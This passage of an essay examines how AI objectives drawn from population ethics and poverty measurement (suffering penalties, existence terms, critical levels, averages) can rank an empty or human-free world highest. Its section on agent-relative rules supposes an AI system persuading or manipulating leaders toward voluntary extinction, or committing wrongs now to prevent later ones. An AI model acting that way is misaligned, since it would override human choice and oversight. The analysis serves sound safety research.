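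A good enough life can still raise the score, as under weak negativism, so the objective does more than penalise suffering. With 13 units of good and 4 of bad, the total would be 1.

D'Alessandro mentions a second argument of Benatar's, based on the harm that people do to others. If the person in the example will cause others 5 units of good and 2 of bad, the totals become 15 good and 6 bad. The weighted total falls from −2 to −3, even though she does more good than harm.

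Another version of deontology reaches a similar conclusion without using weights. Contractualist and rights-based theories usually forbid imposing serious harm on someone without their consent. A child cannot consent to being born, and some philosophers argue that this gives us strong reasons not to have children. Remaining childless violates no one's rights, because people who never exist have no rights.

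### Where the argument against procreation is open to doubt

Step 2 depends on what harm is. On one common account, an act harms a person only if she would have been better off without it. A child with 10 units of good and 4 of bad would not have been better off unborn, so on this account her parents did not harm her by creating her. But MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, observe that deontologists tend to be sceptical of this account. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, offers an alternative on which being badly off is one way of being harmed, and helping to cause that condition can count as harming. Step 2 is easier to defend on her account.

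Step 3 is also open to question. The asymmetry is most convincing when one person suffers the harm and another gets the benefit. When both fall within a single life, a threefold weight on suffering can seem excessive. Suppose that making a reluctant child practise the violin will cause her 4 units of misery and later bring her 10 units of enjoyment. The weighted total is −2, the same as for the life above, yet many parents would think the lessons permissible. A defender could answer that the child already exists and has interests that the lessons serve, whereas a person who has not been created has no interests to serve. That answer has some force, but it relies on a distinction between existing and possible people that is not in the five steps.

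### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen apply similar asymmetries even to everyday acts such as driving to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays or speeds up other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a tiny change in timing can lead to a different child. That child will affect others, including which further children are born. Over the centuries, the trip will cause many deaths and prevent many others, and the driver can't know which.

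They compare driving to the supermarket with rolling a pair of magic dice. Rolling the dice earns you a dollar, but it also either saves a stranger or kills one, with roughly equal chances. Most deontologists would say you should not roll, because the chance of saving someone does not make up for the chance of killing someone. If they are right, the comparison implies that you should not drive to the supermarket either.

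The argument depends on a second asymmetry, which is that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. Suppose that the unforeseeable future contains 100 units of harm and 100 of benefit whatever you do today, and that harms you cause count three times as much as harms you allow. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that benefits count the same whether you cause them or allow them. Driving to the supermarket then scores 100 − 300 = −200, and staying at home scores 100 − 100 = 0. The groceries are worth far less than the 200-point difference, so the conclusion is that you should do as little as possible, perhaps by sitting still for as long as you can.

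They regard this conclusion as absurd and present it as a problem for the asymmetries. They think the most promising way out is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits of such work lie in the same distant future as the unforeseeable harms, and may be large enough to outweigh them.

This escape, working to keep humanity alive, is hard to reconcile with the argument against procreation. If each future life scores −2, preventing extinction makes the total worse because it adds more such lives. The escape is open only to someone who thinks future lives will be good enough to make up for the extra weight on harm.

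Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a less demanding reply. She proposes that when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of suffering harm, judged from what we know beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Driving to the supermarket is as likely to protect any given person from distant harms as to expose her to them. The harms therefore count equally whether you drive or stay at home, so needing groceries is enough reason to drive. D'Alessandro thinks this reply is correct.

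MacAskill and Mogensen had already raised a difficulty for a related reply, which would permit acts that leave nobody worse off in expectation. They imagine a town that can buy an ambulance whose onboard computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of passengers. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a passenger, so the ambulance lowers each resident's overall risk of death. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong to use it. Whether this is also a problem for Unruh depends on how we describe the risk, since the ambulance also creates a new risk of being deliberately run over.

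Her proposal may not help prospective parents. A child who is never conceived has no chance of suffering, whereas a child who is born will almost certainly suffer at some point. If we can compare those two risks, having the child raises the child's risk, and the stronger reason against doing harm still applies. If we cannot compare them, because there is nobody whose risk could have been lower, the proposal may help parents as well as drivers.

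### Rules about one's own acts

Even a system that thought procreation wrong might not be permitted to stop it by force. Deontologists face a well-known puzzle about killing one person to prevent five other killings. The most popular answer is that moral rules are agent-relative, meaning that each agent must follow them itself but need not minimise the total number of violations. An AI system with such rules would refuse to help create new people, and might do very little or shut itself down. It would not kill people to prevent them from having children, although a penalty-only objective would favour doing so if the killing were painless.

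D'Alessandro thinks this protection is incomplete for two reasons. First, an agent's conduct includes its future conduct. Suppose the system expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to create vast numbers of new beings. It would regard its part in this as a series of grave wrongs. If its rule is to minimise its lifetime total of wrongs, it might commit one now to avoid five later. Several philosophers defend rules of this kind. A stricter rule would forbid committing any wrong to prevent another, but the system could still use whatever measures it judged permissible.

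The second reason is that a system that takes its rules seriously would probably also prefer that others follow them. It could try to change people's behaviour without breaking the rules itself, mainly through persuasion. D'Alessandro points out that it might need to convince only a small group of leaders, and that it is hard to say where very skilful persuasion becomes manipulation.

These dangers arise only if the system gives harms a heavy weight, accepts the argument against procreation, and either identifies with its later versions or cares about what others do. It also has to act on the conclusion. Most people who discover that their favourite moral theory condones extinction doubt the theory, but D'Alessandro thinks we cannot rely on an AI system to do the same. He does not claim that every set of moral rules would be dangerous.

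The obvious repairs have problems of their own. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, the life with 10 units of good and 4 of bad would score 2, and creating it could be permissible. But the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters. An absolute ban on acts with any chance of causing a catastrophe would rule out nearly everything, because almost every act has some tiny chance of causing one. A ban on chances above some threshold would give the system no way to choose between two forbidden acts if it had to take one, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

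### Whether an extinction of this kind would be bad

Disagreements about human extinction often depend on the difference between the process of dying out and the absence of people afterwards. Some people think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Others think it would also be bad to lose things such as future happiness, knowledge and art. A third group thinks a world without people would be better, although most of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

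Metzinger's system belongs in the third group. If it honestly persuaded everyone to have no children, and the last generation did not suffer too much, the first group would have little to object to. The second group would regard the result as a disaster. Unlike most of the third group, a pure minimiser gives early death no weight apart from the suffering it causes.

D'Alessandro's system also falls into the third group if it thinks that future lives would not be good enough. It is closer to that group's usual position, because its rules against harming people normally forbid killing. D'Alessandro himself thinks that even voluntary extinction would be a tragedy if it followed a campaign by a highly persuasive AI system. His reason is that a choice people make under severe pressure can be tragic even if it is in some sense voluntary. Someone in the first group could accept this without believing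 that the loss of future generations is bad in itself.

Even people who agreed with the system's ethics would have reason to stop it, because extinction is permanent, while we can usually reverse a decision to restrain an AI system. D'Alessandro notes that we could trust the system's conclusion only if we were confident that its principles were correct, that training had instilled them, that it applied them properly, and that it approximated them well where it could not apply them directly. If these four conditions were independent and we were 90 percent sure of each, we should be only about 66 percent sure that all of them held.

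## Adding positive value for existence

An objective stops favouring the empty world once some populated world that we could bring about scores higher. Adding a positive term achieves this only if the term outweighs the suffering in that world and doesn't add the same amount to the empty world's score.

The world with four people who each suffer 2 units scores −8. Several changes to the formula would raise that score above the empty world's, but each also changes which world ranks highest.

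### A fixed amount for each person

The simplest existence term is a fixed amount, b, for each person:

U = Σ(b − s_i)

As before, b has to exceed the population's average suffering for the populated world to beat the empty one. That average is 2 for the four people, so with b = 5 they score 12. The designer therefore has to guess how much people will suffer when choosing b. If an incurable disease raised everyone's suffering to 6, the four would score −4 and the empty world would score higher again.

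The formula also rewards permanent unconsciousness. Four people who never wake up score 5 each, compared with 3 each if they are awake with a suffering level of 2. Killing the four scores 0, leaving them alone scores 12, and keeping them unconscious scores 20.

Adding b only for beings that can suffer would remove this reward. But someone who lost only the capacity for pain would then also lose her 5 units, even though many people would welcome being unable to feel pain. Adding b for consciousness, which R. N. Smart thought might have value in itself, avoids both problems, but it gives a being with only the dimmest painless experience as much credit as a person with a full life.

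The term b protects people from being killed only if it is added for each year of life, rather than once per life. Suppose that a woman suffers 2 units a year. If b is 5 per life, however long the life is, creating her adds 5 and each year she lives subtracts 2, so creating her and then killing her painlessly scores higher than letting her live. If b is 5 per year, each further year adds 3, so her death would lower the score.

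Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) compare rules for ranking populations in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*. They warn that such a rule may recommend killing people whose lives are worth living if it is applied to single periods. They therefore apply their rules to complete histories and lifetime welfare, so that killing someone shortens a life but doesn't reduce the number of people who ever live. This protects people only if losing good years lowers their lifetime welfare. If the formula counts only suffering, losing years never lowers that welfare and may raise it.

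A fixed amount per person also favours large populations. With b = 5, a thousand people who each suffer 4.9 units score 100, while the original four score 12. Blackorby and colleagues describe this trade-off using the critical level, the welfare at which an added person leaves the score unchanged. If we write a person's welfare as minus her suffering, the critical level here is −5. They reject negative critical levels because adding people whose lives are not worth living can then raise the score.

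That objection depends on what s_i measures. If s_i counts only the suffering in a life that also contains joys, a life with 4.9 units of suffering may be well worth living. If s_i measures how far the bad in a life outweighs the good, creating that person raises the objective by 0.1 even though they would have good reason to regret being born.

### A lump sum and a target population

To preserve humanity without rewarding larger populations, a designer could add a single fixed bonus, B, if anyone exists. With B = 100, the four people, whose suffering totals 8 units, score 92. But one person who suffers 2 units scores 98, and one who doesn't suffer scores 100. The smallest population with the least suffering scores highest, so the objective favours painlessly killing three of the four.

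An example from Blackorby and colleagues shows another problem. A group leaves Earth, settles on a distant planet and permanently loses contact, so neither group can affect the other. Blackorby and colleagues think each group should be able to rank its own options without knowing whether the other still exists, a requirement they call existence independence. The lump sum violates this requirement. If the colonists are alive, the total includes the 100 units whether or not anyone lives on Earth. The four people on Earth then contribute only −8, so the score is higher if Earth is empty. An AI system with this objective would need to know whether anyone lived elsewhere before it could decide whether to keep anyone alive on Earth.

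A third existence term pays b per person up to a target population, N*:

U = b·min(N, N*) − Σs_i

Here N is the number of people. The smaller of N and N* always equals N* minus the number of people missing from the target, so:

b·min(N, N*) = b·N* − b·max(0, N* − N)

The term b·N* is the same in every world, so it can't affect the ranking. Adding b for each person up to the target is therefore equivalent to subtracting b for each person short of it. The table uses b = 5 and a target of four.

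| World | Payment up to the target | Penalty for missing people |
|---|---|---|
| Four people who each suffer 2 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| Three people who each suffer 2 | 15 − 6 = 9 | −5 − 6 = −11 |
| Eight people who each suffer 2 | 20 − 16 = 4 | 0 − 16 = −16 |
| Nobody | 0 | −20 |

The two columns differ by 20 in every row. No score in the last column is above zero, but the empty world scores lowest because the penalty for missing people applies even when nobody exists.

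The target protects only the number of people it specifies. Painlessly killing four of the eight people in the table raises the score from 4 to 12. With a target of one billion in a world of eight billion, seven billion people would be surplus. Setting the target at one person is equivalent to the lump sum, and setting it higher than any possible population is equivalent to the fixed amount per person.

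### Happiness and weighted suffering

Existence terms ignore how good a life is. An alternative is to count happiness, as weak negativism does, and multiply suffering by a weight k:

U = H − kS

Suppose a world's score is H − kS, where H is its total happiness, S is its total suffering and k is the weight on suffering. An empty world scores zero, so a populated world with some suffering scores higher only if k is less than H/S. To rule out the empty world as the optimum, k must therefore be less than the highest H/S of any feasible populated world. If one of those worlds has happiness and no suffering, any finite k is enough.

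Suppose each of the four people also has 5 units of happiness. Then H is 20, S is 8, and k must be below 2.5. If a treatment halves their suffering, the limit rises to 5. The life used earlier to illustrate D'Alessandro's argument also has a happiness-to-suffering ratio of 2.5, so it fails this condition when harms count three times as much as benefits.

This formula also does better than existence terms when people lose the capacity to suffer. With k = 2, the four people score 4. If they become permanently unconscious, they score 0, the same as if they were dead. If they lose only their capacity for pain, they score 20. Most people would rank these outcomes in the same order.

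But even when the total is positive, killing someone can raise it. Suppose k is 2, three people each have 5 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a fourth has 5 of each. The first three score 3 each and the fourth scores −5, for a total of 4. Killing the fourth painlessly would raise the total to 9. Curing her would raise it further, but if no cure exists, her survival lowers the total even if she wants to live.

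### Critical levels above zero

Blackorby and colleagues favour a sum in which each person counts only to the extent that her lifetime welfare, u_i, exceeds a critical level c:

U = Σ(u_i − c)

On their scale, a life at zero is neutral and a life above zero is worth living. If each of the four people has 5 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, each has a welfare of 3. The group then scores 4 with c = 2 and −4 with c = 4. A positive critical level is the opposite of an existence term because it subtracts value for each person instead of adding it.

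A critical level is attractive because it stops the sum from favouring the number of people over their quality of life. Blackorby and colleagues use a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a parent can spend resources on a disabled child or on having a second child. The first choice gives the parent a welfare of 6 and the child 5. The second gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The totals are 11 and 12, so a simple sum favours having the second child, which many people find wrong. Subtracting a critical level of 2 from each person's welfare changes the totals to 7 and 6, which reverses the ranking.

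Subtracting a critical level c from each person's welfare can make the empty world optimal again. If the empty world scores zero and no feasible population has an average welfare above c, then no feasible population scores higher than the empty world, even if every life would be worth living. With a high critical level, adding a person improves the score only if that person would live very well.

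A positive critical level also leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. If c is 30, one person with a miserable life at −30 scores −60, while four people with lives worth living, at 10 each, score −80 in total. Under this rule, creating the one miserable person is therefore better than creating the four.

Blackorby and colleagues let the critical level vary with the number of people who already exist. This gives a single form that covers every sum so far except the one with weighted suffering. In the sums with existence terms, a person's welfare is minus her suffering.

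| Formula | Critical level for the first person | Critical level for later people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount b per person | −b | −b |
| Lump sum B | −B | 0 |
| Target population N* | −b | −b up to the target, then 0 |
| Positive critical level c | c | c |

They show that, given their basic axioms, existence independence requires the same critical level for everyone. The lump sum and the target fail this requirement. The fixed amount meets it, but with a negative critical level.

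They look for a rule without any of these faults and reach an impossibility result. No rule that meets their basic axioms can be independent of the welfare of people whom a choice doesn't affect, avoid negative critical levels, and avoid both the sadistic conclusion and the "repugnant conclusion", which favours huge populations with lives barely worth living. They describe some restricted rules that avoid both conclusions. Under those rules, however, whether the parent should have a second child can depend on how well Euclid's life went. Blackorby and colleagues therefore defend a positive critical level and accept the sadistic conclusion.

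### Lexical priority and thresholds

If reducing suffering has full lexical priority, happiness only breaks ties between worlds with equal suffering, so the four people rank below the empty world however happy they are. A happy world without any suffering would rank above the empty one, but if no such world is feasible, the empty world is still optimal.

A lexical threshold limits the priority to the worst suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) examines a view on which some lives are so terrible that adding one makes the world worse, however many happy lives are added with it. Happiness can still outweigh milder suffering. If none of the four people comes close to the threshold, their world can rank above the empty one. But if every feasible populated world contains at least one life beyond the threshold, the empty world still ranks highest.

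Mogensen doesn't endorse this view, but derives it from assumptions that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
2. One tortured life is therefore worse than any number of those slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a million of them, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which contradicts step 1.
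3. However many happy lives we add to a world, adding enough slightly bad lives alongside them makes the world worse overall.
4. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding it alongside the happy lives also makes the world worse overall.

The argument assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the rankings.

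Mogensen considers the conclusion's apparent support for extinction its most serious problem. Somebody in the future seems virtually certain to have a life beyond the threshold, in which case it would be better if nobody else were ever born. He gives two reasons why this is less damaging than the corresponding objection to negative utilitarianism. First, the view ranks populations but doesn't determine what we should do, so we might have other reasons to preserve humanity. Second, the threshold could be so extreme that we are unsure whether anyone will ever cross it. But if we set it there for this reason, the view would add little about the torture that people actually suffer.

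Someone could weaken the view by dropping the assumption that we can rank any two populations. It might then take ten billion tortured lives to make adding happy lives bad overall. Mogensen doubts that this helps much, citing an estimate of 10²⁸ for the expected number of future people. For fewer than ten billion of them to have tortured lives, each person's chance of such a life would need to be below one in a billion billion.

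Denying step 3 does more to prevent an empty world from being the best outcome. Under lexical total utilitarianism, each life has one score for deep and important things, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial goods and bads. Worlds are ranked by their total on the first score, and the second only breaks ties. One excellent life might score (10, 0) and a trillion slightly bad lives (0, −1) each. Together they total (10, −1 trillion), which still ranks above the empty world's (0, 0).

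This could matter for the actual world because, as Mogensen notes, there are about 10,000 trillion ants, and most sentient animals may have short lives that are slightly worse than neutral. If welfare is simply added up, these lives could outweigh all the happiness there is. On the two-score view they couldn't, provided they were bad only in trivial ways. A drawback of this view is that one excellent life would justify creating any number of these slightly bad ones.

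In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens leave when they learn this. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because using the child in this way is wrong, rather than because her suffering passes a threshold beyond which no amount of happiness could outweigh it. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery but would be destroyed by the effort to save her.

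### The repugnant conclusion

Adding up positive welfare can make a very large population with drab lives the best outcome. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If ten billion excellent lives score 100 each, their total is one trillion, and slightly more than a trillion lives that score 1 each have a higher total.

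Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that we should accept this conclusion. He compares three worlds:

| World | Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same people at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and all the additional people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since it has a higher total, a higher average and an equal distribution. By transitivity, Z is better than A. Rejecting transitivity would avoid this conclusion, but someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P would pay a little for each trade and end up with the option she started with, but less money.

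Huemer also explains why people might wrongly recoil from Z. We tend to imagine living in each world and ask which we would prefer, ignoring how many others get to live. We are also bad at imagining large numbers. These biases give us reason to trust our reaction to Z less, though not to discard it.

A defender of critical levels would reject the first comparison. With a critical level of c = 30, A scores 70 million and A+ scores −2.8 billion, because each life at 1 counts as −29. The defender has to say that A+ is far worse than A, even though it benefits everyone in A and adds only lives worth living. Huemer's reply to people who doubt that the additional lives count is that A+ is still better for the people who exist in both worlds. This doesn't rebut the defender, who gives the additional lives negative weight rather than no weight.

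Huemer also says the 99 million would rather live at 1 than not live at all. Blackorby and colleagues deny that anyone can gain by being brought into existence, because a person who doesn't exist has no interests. If they are right, Huemer's first comparison loses some of its support.

The ranking of Z also depends heavily on where we set zero. If we set it 4 units too low, lives in Z are really at −1 and the total is −100 million, which is worse than an empty world. World A would still score 96 million. Experts' scores for the welfare of the same farm animals can differ by more than 4 units, so an AI system maximising total welfare could create an enormous population of bad lives because of a modest measurement error.

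*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of scenarios for advanced AI, describes a system of this kind. Its objective would give weight to the number of people as well as each person's welfare, whereas maximising average welfare would favour a small population.

### When the larger population includes people in agony

The very repugnant conclusion adds people with terrible lives to the drab population. Suppose we can create either one million people with welfare 100, for a total of 100 million, or one million people at −100 together with 201 million at 1. The second option totals 101 million, so the simple sum ranks it higher.

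Giving the terrible lives extra weight only increases the number of drab lives needed to offset them. If negative welfare counts ten times as much, the million people in agony contribute −1 billion, and 1.101 billion lives at 1 bring the total back to 101 million. A positive critical level prevents lives barely above zero from offsetting the agony, but enough lives barely above the critical level still can. If the terrible lives are beyond a lexical threshold, no number of drab lives can offset them.

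A penalty-only objective avoids this conclusion because drab lives can't make up for agony. But if it adds up all suffering, it allows a similar trade, as with the scientist who cures colds through agonising experiments. It would create a thousand people who each suffer 1,000 units (one million in total) to spare two billion others 0.001 units each (two million in total).

### A proposed AI objective with a negative term for each person

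*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that AI systems should promote people's power to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures a person's power, W, in bits. Someone who can reliably choose between two goals has 1 bit, and someone who can choose between four has 2. Each person contributes −2^(−W) to the objective, which is −1 for 0 bits, −1/2 for 1 bit and −1/4 for 2 bits. More power brings a person's contribution closer to zero but never makes it positive.

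This form protects people with little power. Taking away a person's last choice between two goals lowers that person's term by 1/2, and no increase in the power of another person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it. The system's reward is −Sᵏ, where S is the sum of the sizes of these terms and k is greater than 1. If k is 2, four people with 1 bit each give S = 2 and a reward of −(2²) = −4. With no people, the reward would be zero, the highest possible.

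Heitzig and Potham's formula takes the set of humans as given, so whether it rewards killing depends on whether a dead person stays in the set. If she drops out, killing one of the four people improves the reward from −4 to −2.25. If she stays in with no power, her term is −1 or lower and the reward falls to −6.25 or less. The second reading fits Heitzig and Potham's aims better, since they want the system to protect people from harm.

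Even if the dead stayed in the set, the objective would still discourage having children. If the set grows when a child is born, the child adds a negative term, even if she grows up to have a lot of power. Adding 1 for each person would fix this. A person with 1 bit would then contribute 1/2 instead of −1/2, and four such people would outscore the empty set. But the last step of the formula works only for negative totals, so the designers would have to change that step too.

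### Shapiro's heuristic imperatives

David Shapiro, who makes videos about AI, has proposed three "heuristic imperatives" for AI systems: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding, each "in the universe". The first alone would only penalise suffering. The other two add positive terms, which might seem to solve the problem.

The GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives* describes prosperity as well-being, flourishing and economic growth for all life forms. The principles should benefit "all life forms, including humans and machines", and the imperative to increase understanding covers AI systems as well as people. A world without humans could therefore satisfy the imperatives for both prosperity and understanding. In the forum thread *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, one commenter describes the result: "AI is prosperous and all-knowing. No people,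 hence zero suffering."

Suppose we score a world by prosperity plus understanding minus suffering. A world of four people might have 12 units of prosperity, 5 of understanding and 8 of suffering, for a total of 9. A world of machines that feel nothing might have 12, 100 and 0, for a total of 112. The second world is empty in the sense that nothing in it can suffer, but it still scores far above zero, so the positive terms fail because prosperity and understanding can exist in an empty world too.

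GATO Framework, however, calls for AI systems to pursue all three imperatives at once and balance them as people balance their own needs and motives, rather than add them up. It also describes prosperity as a thriving ecosystem in which all can coexist, and a world without people or animals would hardly fit that description. This counts against the commenter's reading, but the wording doesn't set a minimum for human survival or specify how much prosperity may be given up to reduce suffering.

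In another thread, *What is a heuristic imperative?*, the original poster explains that the new name replaced "core objective functions", which was inaccurate and vague. A critic objects that "suffering" and "prosperity" are still undefined, and someone replies that ChatGPT understands the subject with more nuance than either of them does. If so, the protection would come from the model's understanding of what people want rather than from the three imperatives.

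### Protecting welfare without protecting humans

Even if only sentient beings count towards the positive terms, the highest-ranked world may not contain humans. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay, warns that maximising total well-being could recommend replacing humans with happier AI systems. If sentient machines could produce more pleasure from the same resources, maximising the total would favour giving the resources to them. Suppose the four people have a net welfare of 3 each, and their resources could instead support forty digital minds at 30 each. Replacing the people would raise the total from 12 to 1,200. Knutsson's replacement argument against traditional utilitarianism makes the same point.

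The essay also claims that utilitarians have a dangerous influence at AI companies. Its evidence includes personal and professional ties to effective altruism, and an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. The essay concedes that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction. This is weak evidence of what they would do, but the calculation that can favour replacing humans doesn't depend on it.

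*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents the same choice with a single parameter, λ, in its measure of total welfare. At λ = 0, AI is only a tool, and resources that AI systems use for their own ends are a loss. On the opposite view, AI systems are our legitimate successors, and human consumption could fall to zero without making the outcome worse if the AI systems' welfare were high enough.

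Counting only human welfare would prevent this kind of replacement, but it would ignore any suffering of animals or sentient machines. It would also still allow an AI system to replace existing people with happier humans.

The essay recommends a theory called Eigenism, which weights each being's welfare by how closely connected it is to whoever is judging. People would then have strong reasons to preserve their families and societies. The essay suggests that AI systems should follow such a theory too, but if an AI system measured connection from its own position, the beings closest to it might be other AI systems.

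## Dividing by population: poverty indices that improve when the poor die

An objective that adds up suffering gives a large population a worse score than a small one whose members live equally well, because more people are there to suffer. Population-relative normalisation removes this effect by dividing total suffering or deprivation by the number of people. Governments do this when they report the share of their citizens who are poor. A raw count could make a large rich country look worse than a small destitute one.

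A poverty index that divides by population can fall because poor people have died. Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021), in *Too Young to Die*, introduce this problem with the case of Botswana. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of its people in extreme poverty fell from 33.6 to 29.5 percent, which on its own looks like progress, but life expectancy fell from 63.6 to 45.6 years.

### The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke index

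Most economists who measure poverty use a family of indices that James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed in 1984:

P_α = (1/N) Σ ((z − y_i)/z)^α, with the sum taken over the poor

Here N is the number of living people, z is the poverty line and y_i is the income of poor person i. The fraction (z − y_i)/z is that person's gap, so someone living on half the poverty line has a gap of 0.5.

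The exponent α determines how much the depth of poverty matters. With α = 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the index is the headcount ratio, the share of people who are poor. With α = 1, the index is the poverty gap, which averages the gaps over the whole population and counts a non-poor person's gap as zero. With α = 2, the index squares each gap, so a person with a gap of 0.8 counts sixteen times as much as one with a gap of 0.2.

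Economists wanted the higher exponents because of a fault in the headcount ratio. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1976 that taking income from poor people leaves the ratio unchanged, since they were already poor. Any α above zero corrects this. If α is above 1, the index also rises when money moves from a poor person to someone richer.

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, and each belongs to a living person. A government that tries to minimise the index therefore has a penalty-only objective, apart from the division by N.

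Suppose that ten people are alive and four of them live on half the poverty line.

| | Headcount ratio | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alive | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One poor person dies | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| All four poor people die | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three indices improve, although nobody's income has risen. Kanbur and Mukherjee, in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (working paper 2003, journal article 2007), consider this an even more glaring fault than the one Sen found. Economists now call it the mortality paradox. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox* (2016), define it as lower measured poverty when the poor have worse chances of survival.

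Conversely, a health programme that saves poor people's lives can make the index worse. *Integrating mortality into poverty measurement through the Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2025) compares two imaginary societies in which one poor person and one non-poor person are born each year. Non-poor people live for four years in both. In the first society, poor people live for one year, so one of the five living people is poor and the headcount ratio is 20 percent. In the second, poor people live for three years, so three of the seven living people are poor and the ratio rises to 43 percent.

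Kanbur and Mukherjee present the paradox as general, but Lefèbvre and colleagues show that indices with α above zero can rise or fall when a poor person dies. Suppose that three of the ten people live on half the poverty line and a fourth lives on 95 percent of it. If the fourth dies, the headcount ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.33, but the poverty gap rises from 0.155 to 0.167 because her gap of 0.05 was below the population's average.

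### Who an average rewards removing

Removing someone lowers an average whenever her own figure is above it. Kanbur and Mukherjee quote the economist Tyler Cowen's similar point that maximising average happiness implies that everyone below the mean should die.

The same holds for suffering. If four people suffer 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, the mean is 2.5. Painlessly killing the person who suffers 4 lowers it to 2, killing the person who suffers 3 lowers it to 1.5, and killing the person who suffers 2 leaves one survivor and a mean of 1. Killing anyone who suffers more than the mean lowers it, so the process stops only when all the survivors suffer equally. Minimising the mean therefore spares only the people who suffer least, whereas minimising total suffering would favour killing them too.

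Dividing by population also means that a birth can improve the score, which never happens when penalties are simply added up. If the same four people have a child who will suffer 2 units, total suffering rises from 10 to 12 but the mean falls from 2.5 to 2.4. A non-poor child improves a poverty index in the same way, since 4 poor people out of 11 is a lower share than 4 out of 10.

However, minimising mean suffering can also favour creating miserable people. If four people each suffer 100 units, adding a child who suffers 90 lowers the mean to 98. The child's life might be terrible, but it lowers the mean because the others suffer more. An objective that minimises total suffering avoids this mistake.

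Removing people's capacity to suffer can still improve the score. If all four people become permanently unconscious and still count towards the population, the mean is 0/4, or zero. Making only the worst-off unconscious also lowers the mean, because their suffering is removed from the total but they stay in the denominator. If unconscious people no longer count, making all four unconscious leaves no one to average over, just as killing everyone does.

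### The average when nobody is left

In an empty world, total suffering and population are both zero, so average suffering is 0/0, which is undefined. The formula therefore doesn't rank the empty world above or below any other.

We also can't find a natural value for an empty world by shrinking the population step by step. With one survivor left, the headcount ratio is 1 if she is poor and 0 if she is not. Whatever value we give the empty world will therefore differ from the ratio just before the last death in at least one of these cases.

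Someone who has to compare the empty world with others must therefore choose a value, and the choice decides the ranking:

- If the value is 0, no population can rank above the empty world, which restores the original problem.
- If the value is worse than any population's average, the empty world comes last. But the penalty then has no bearer, like the penalties on missing people in the last section.
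- If the value lies between these, say an average suffering of 2, the empty world ranks highest whenever no available population can bring its average below 2.

It is easy to give an empty population a poverty score of zero by accident. It seems natural to say that a country with no inhabitants has no poverty, and a programmer whose code has to return a number for an empty list might well enter 0. Baland and colleagues avoid the choice by excluding any case in which nobody is alive or prematurely dead. This is sensible for measuring poverty in real countries, but leaving the case undefined in an objective that a powerful agent will pursue only postpones the choice.

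Dividing by the original population of ten, however many people die, would avoid the undefined fraction. But dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which total is smallest, so the empty world is still optimal, as it was with the simple sum. The score falls from 4/10 to 3/10 if one poor person dies, and to 0/10 if everyone dies. To stop deaths from improving the score, the numerator must count the dead as well.

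### Giving the dead an income

Kanbur and Mukherjee propose keeping people in the calculation after they die. They choose a normative lifetime, L, of about 80 years, and measure poverty over everyone born in the last L years, alive or dead. They accept that choosing this group is a moral decision, since few people would want deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages to affect today's figures.

In their simplest model, incomes never change, and each person who dies is replaced by one person with the same income. Suppose that the four poor people die at 40 and the six others at 80. For every poor person alive today, another would still be alive if she had reached 80. Counting these missing people as poor gives 8 poor people and 6 others, so the headcount ratio is 8/14, or 0.57, instead of 0.40.

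Other indices in the family also require assigning an income to each dead person. Assigning her the income she had in life leaves her contribution unchanged, while assigning her a lower one means that her death makes the index worse. Kanbur and Mukherjee favour the lower figure, assuming that a person is better off alive. In a footnote they consider the opposite view, that death might put a poor person out of her misery, and reply only that this would lead back to the repugnant conclusion.

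In one of their examples, the population with fewer poor people gets a worse score because its poor die younger. The normative lifetime is 100 years, and poor people earn exactly the subsistence amount while they live and count as having nothing for the remaining years. In the first population, 20 percent are poor and live for 50 years, which gives an index of 20 × 0.5 = 10 percent. In the second, 15 percent are poor and live for 30 years, which gives 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 percent.

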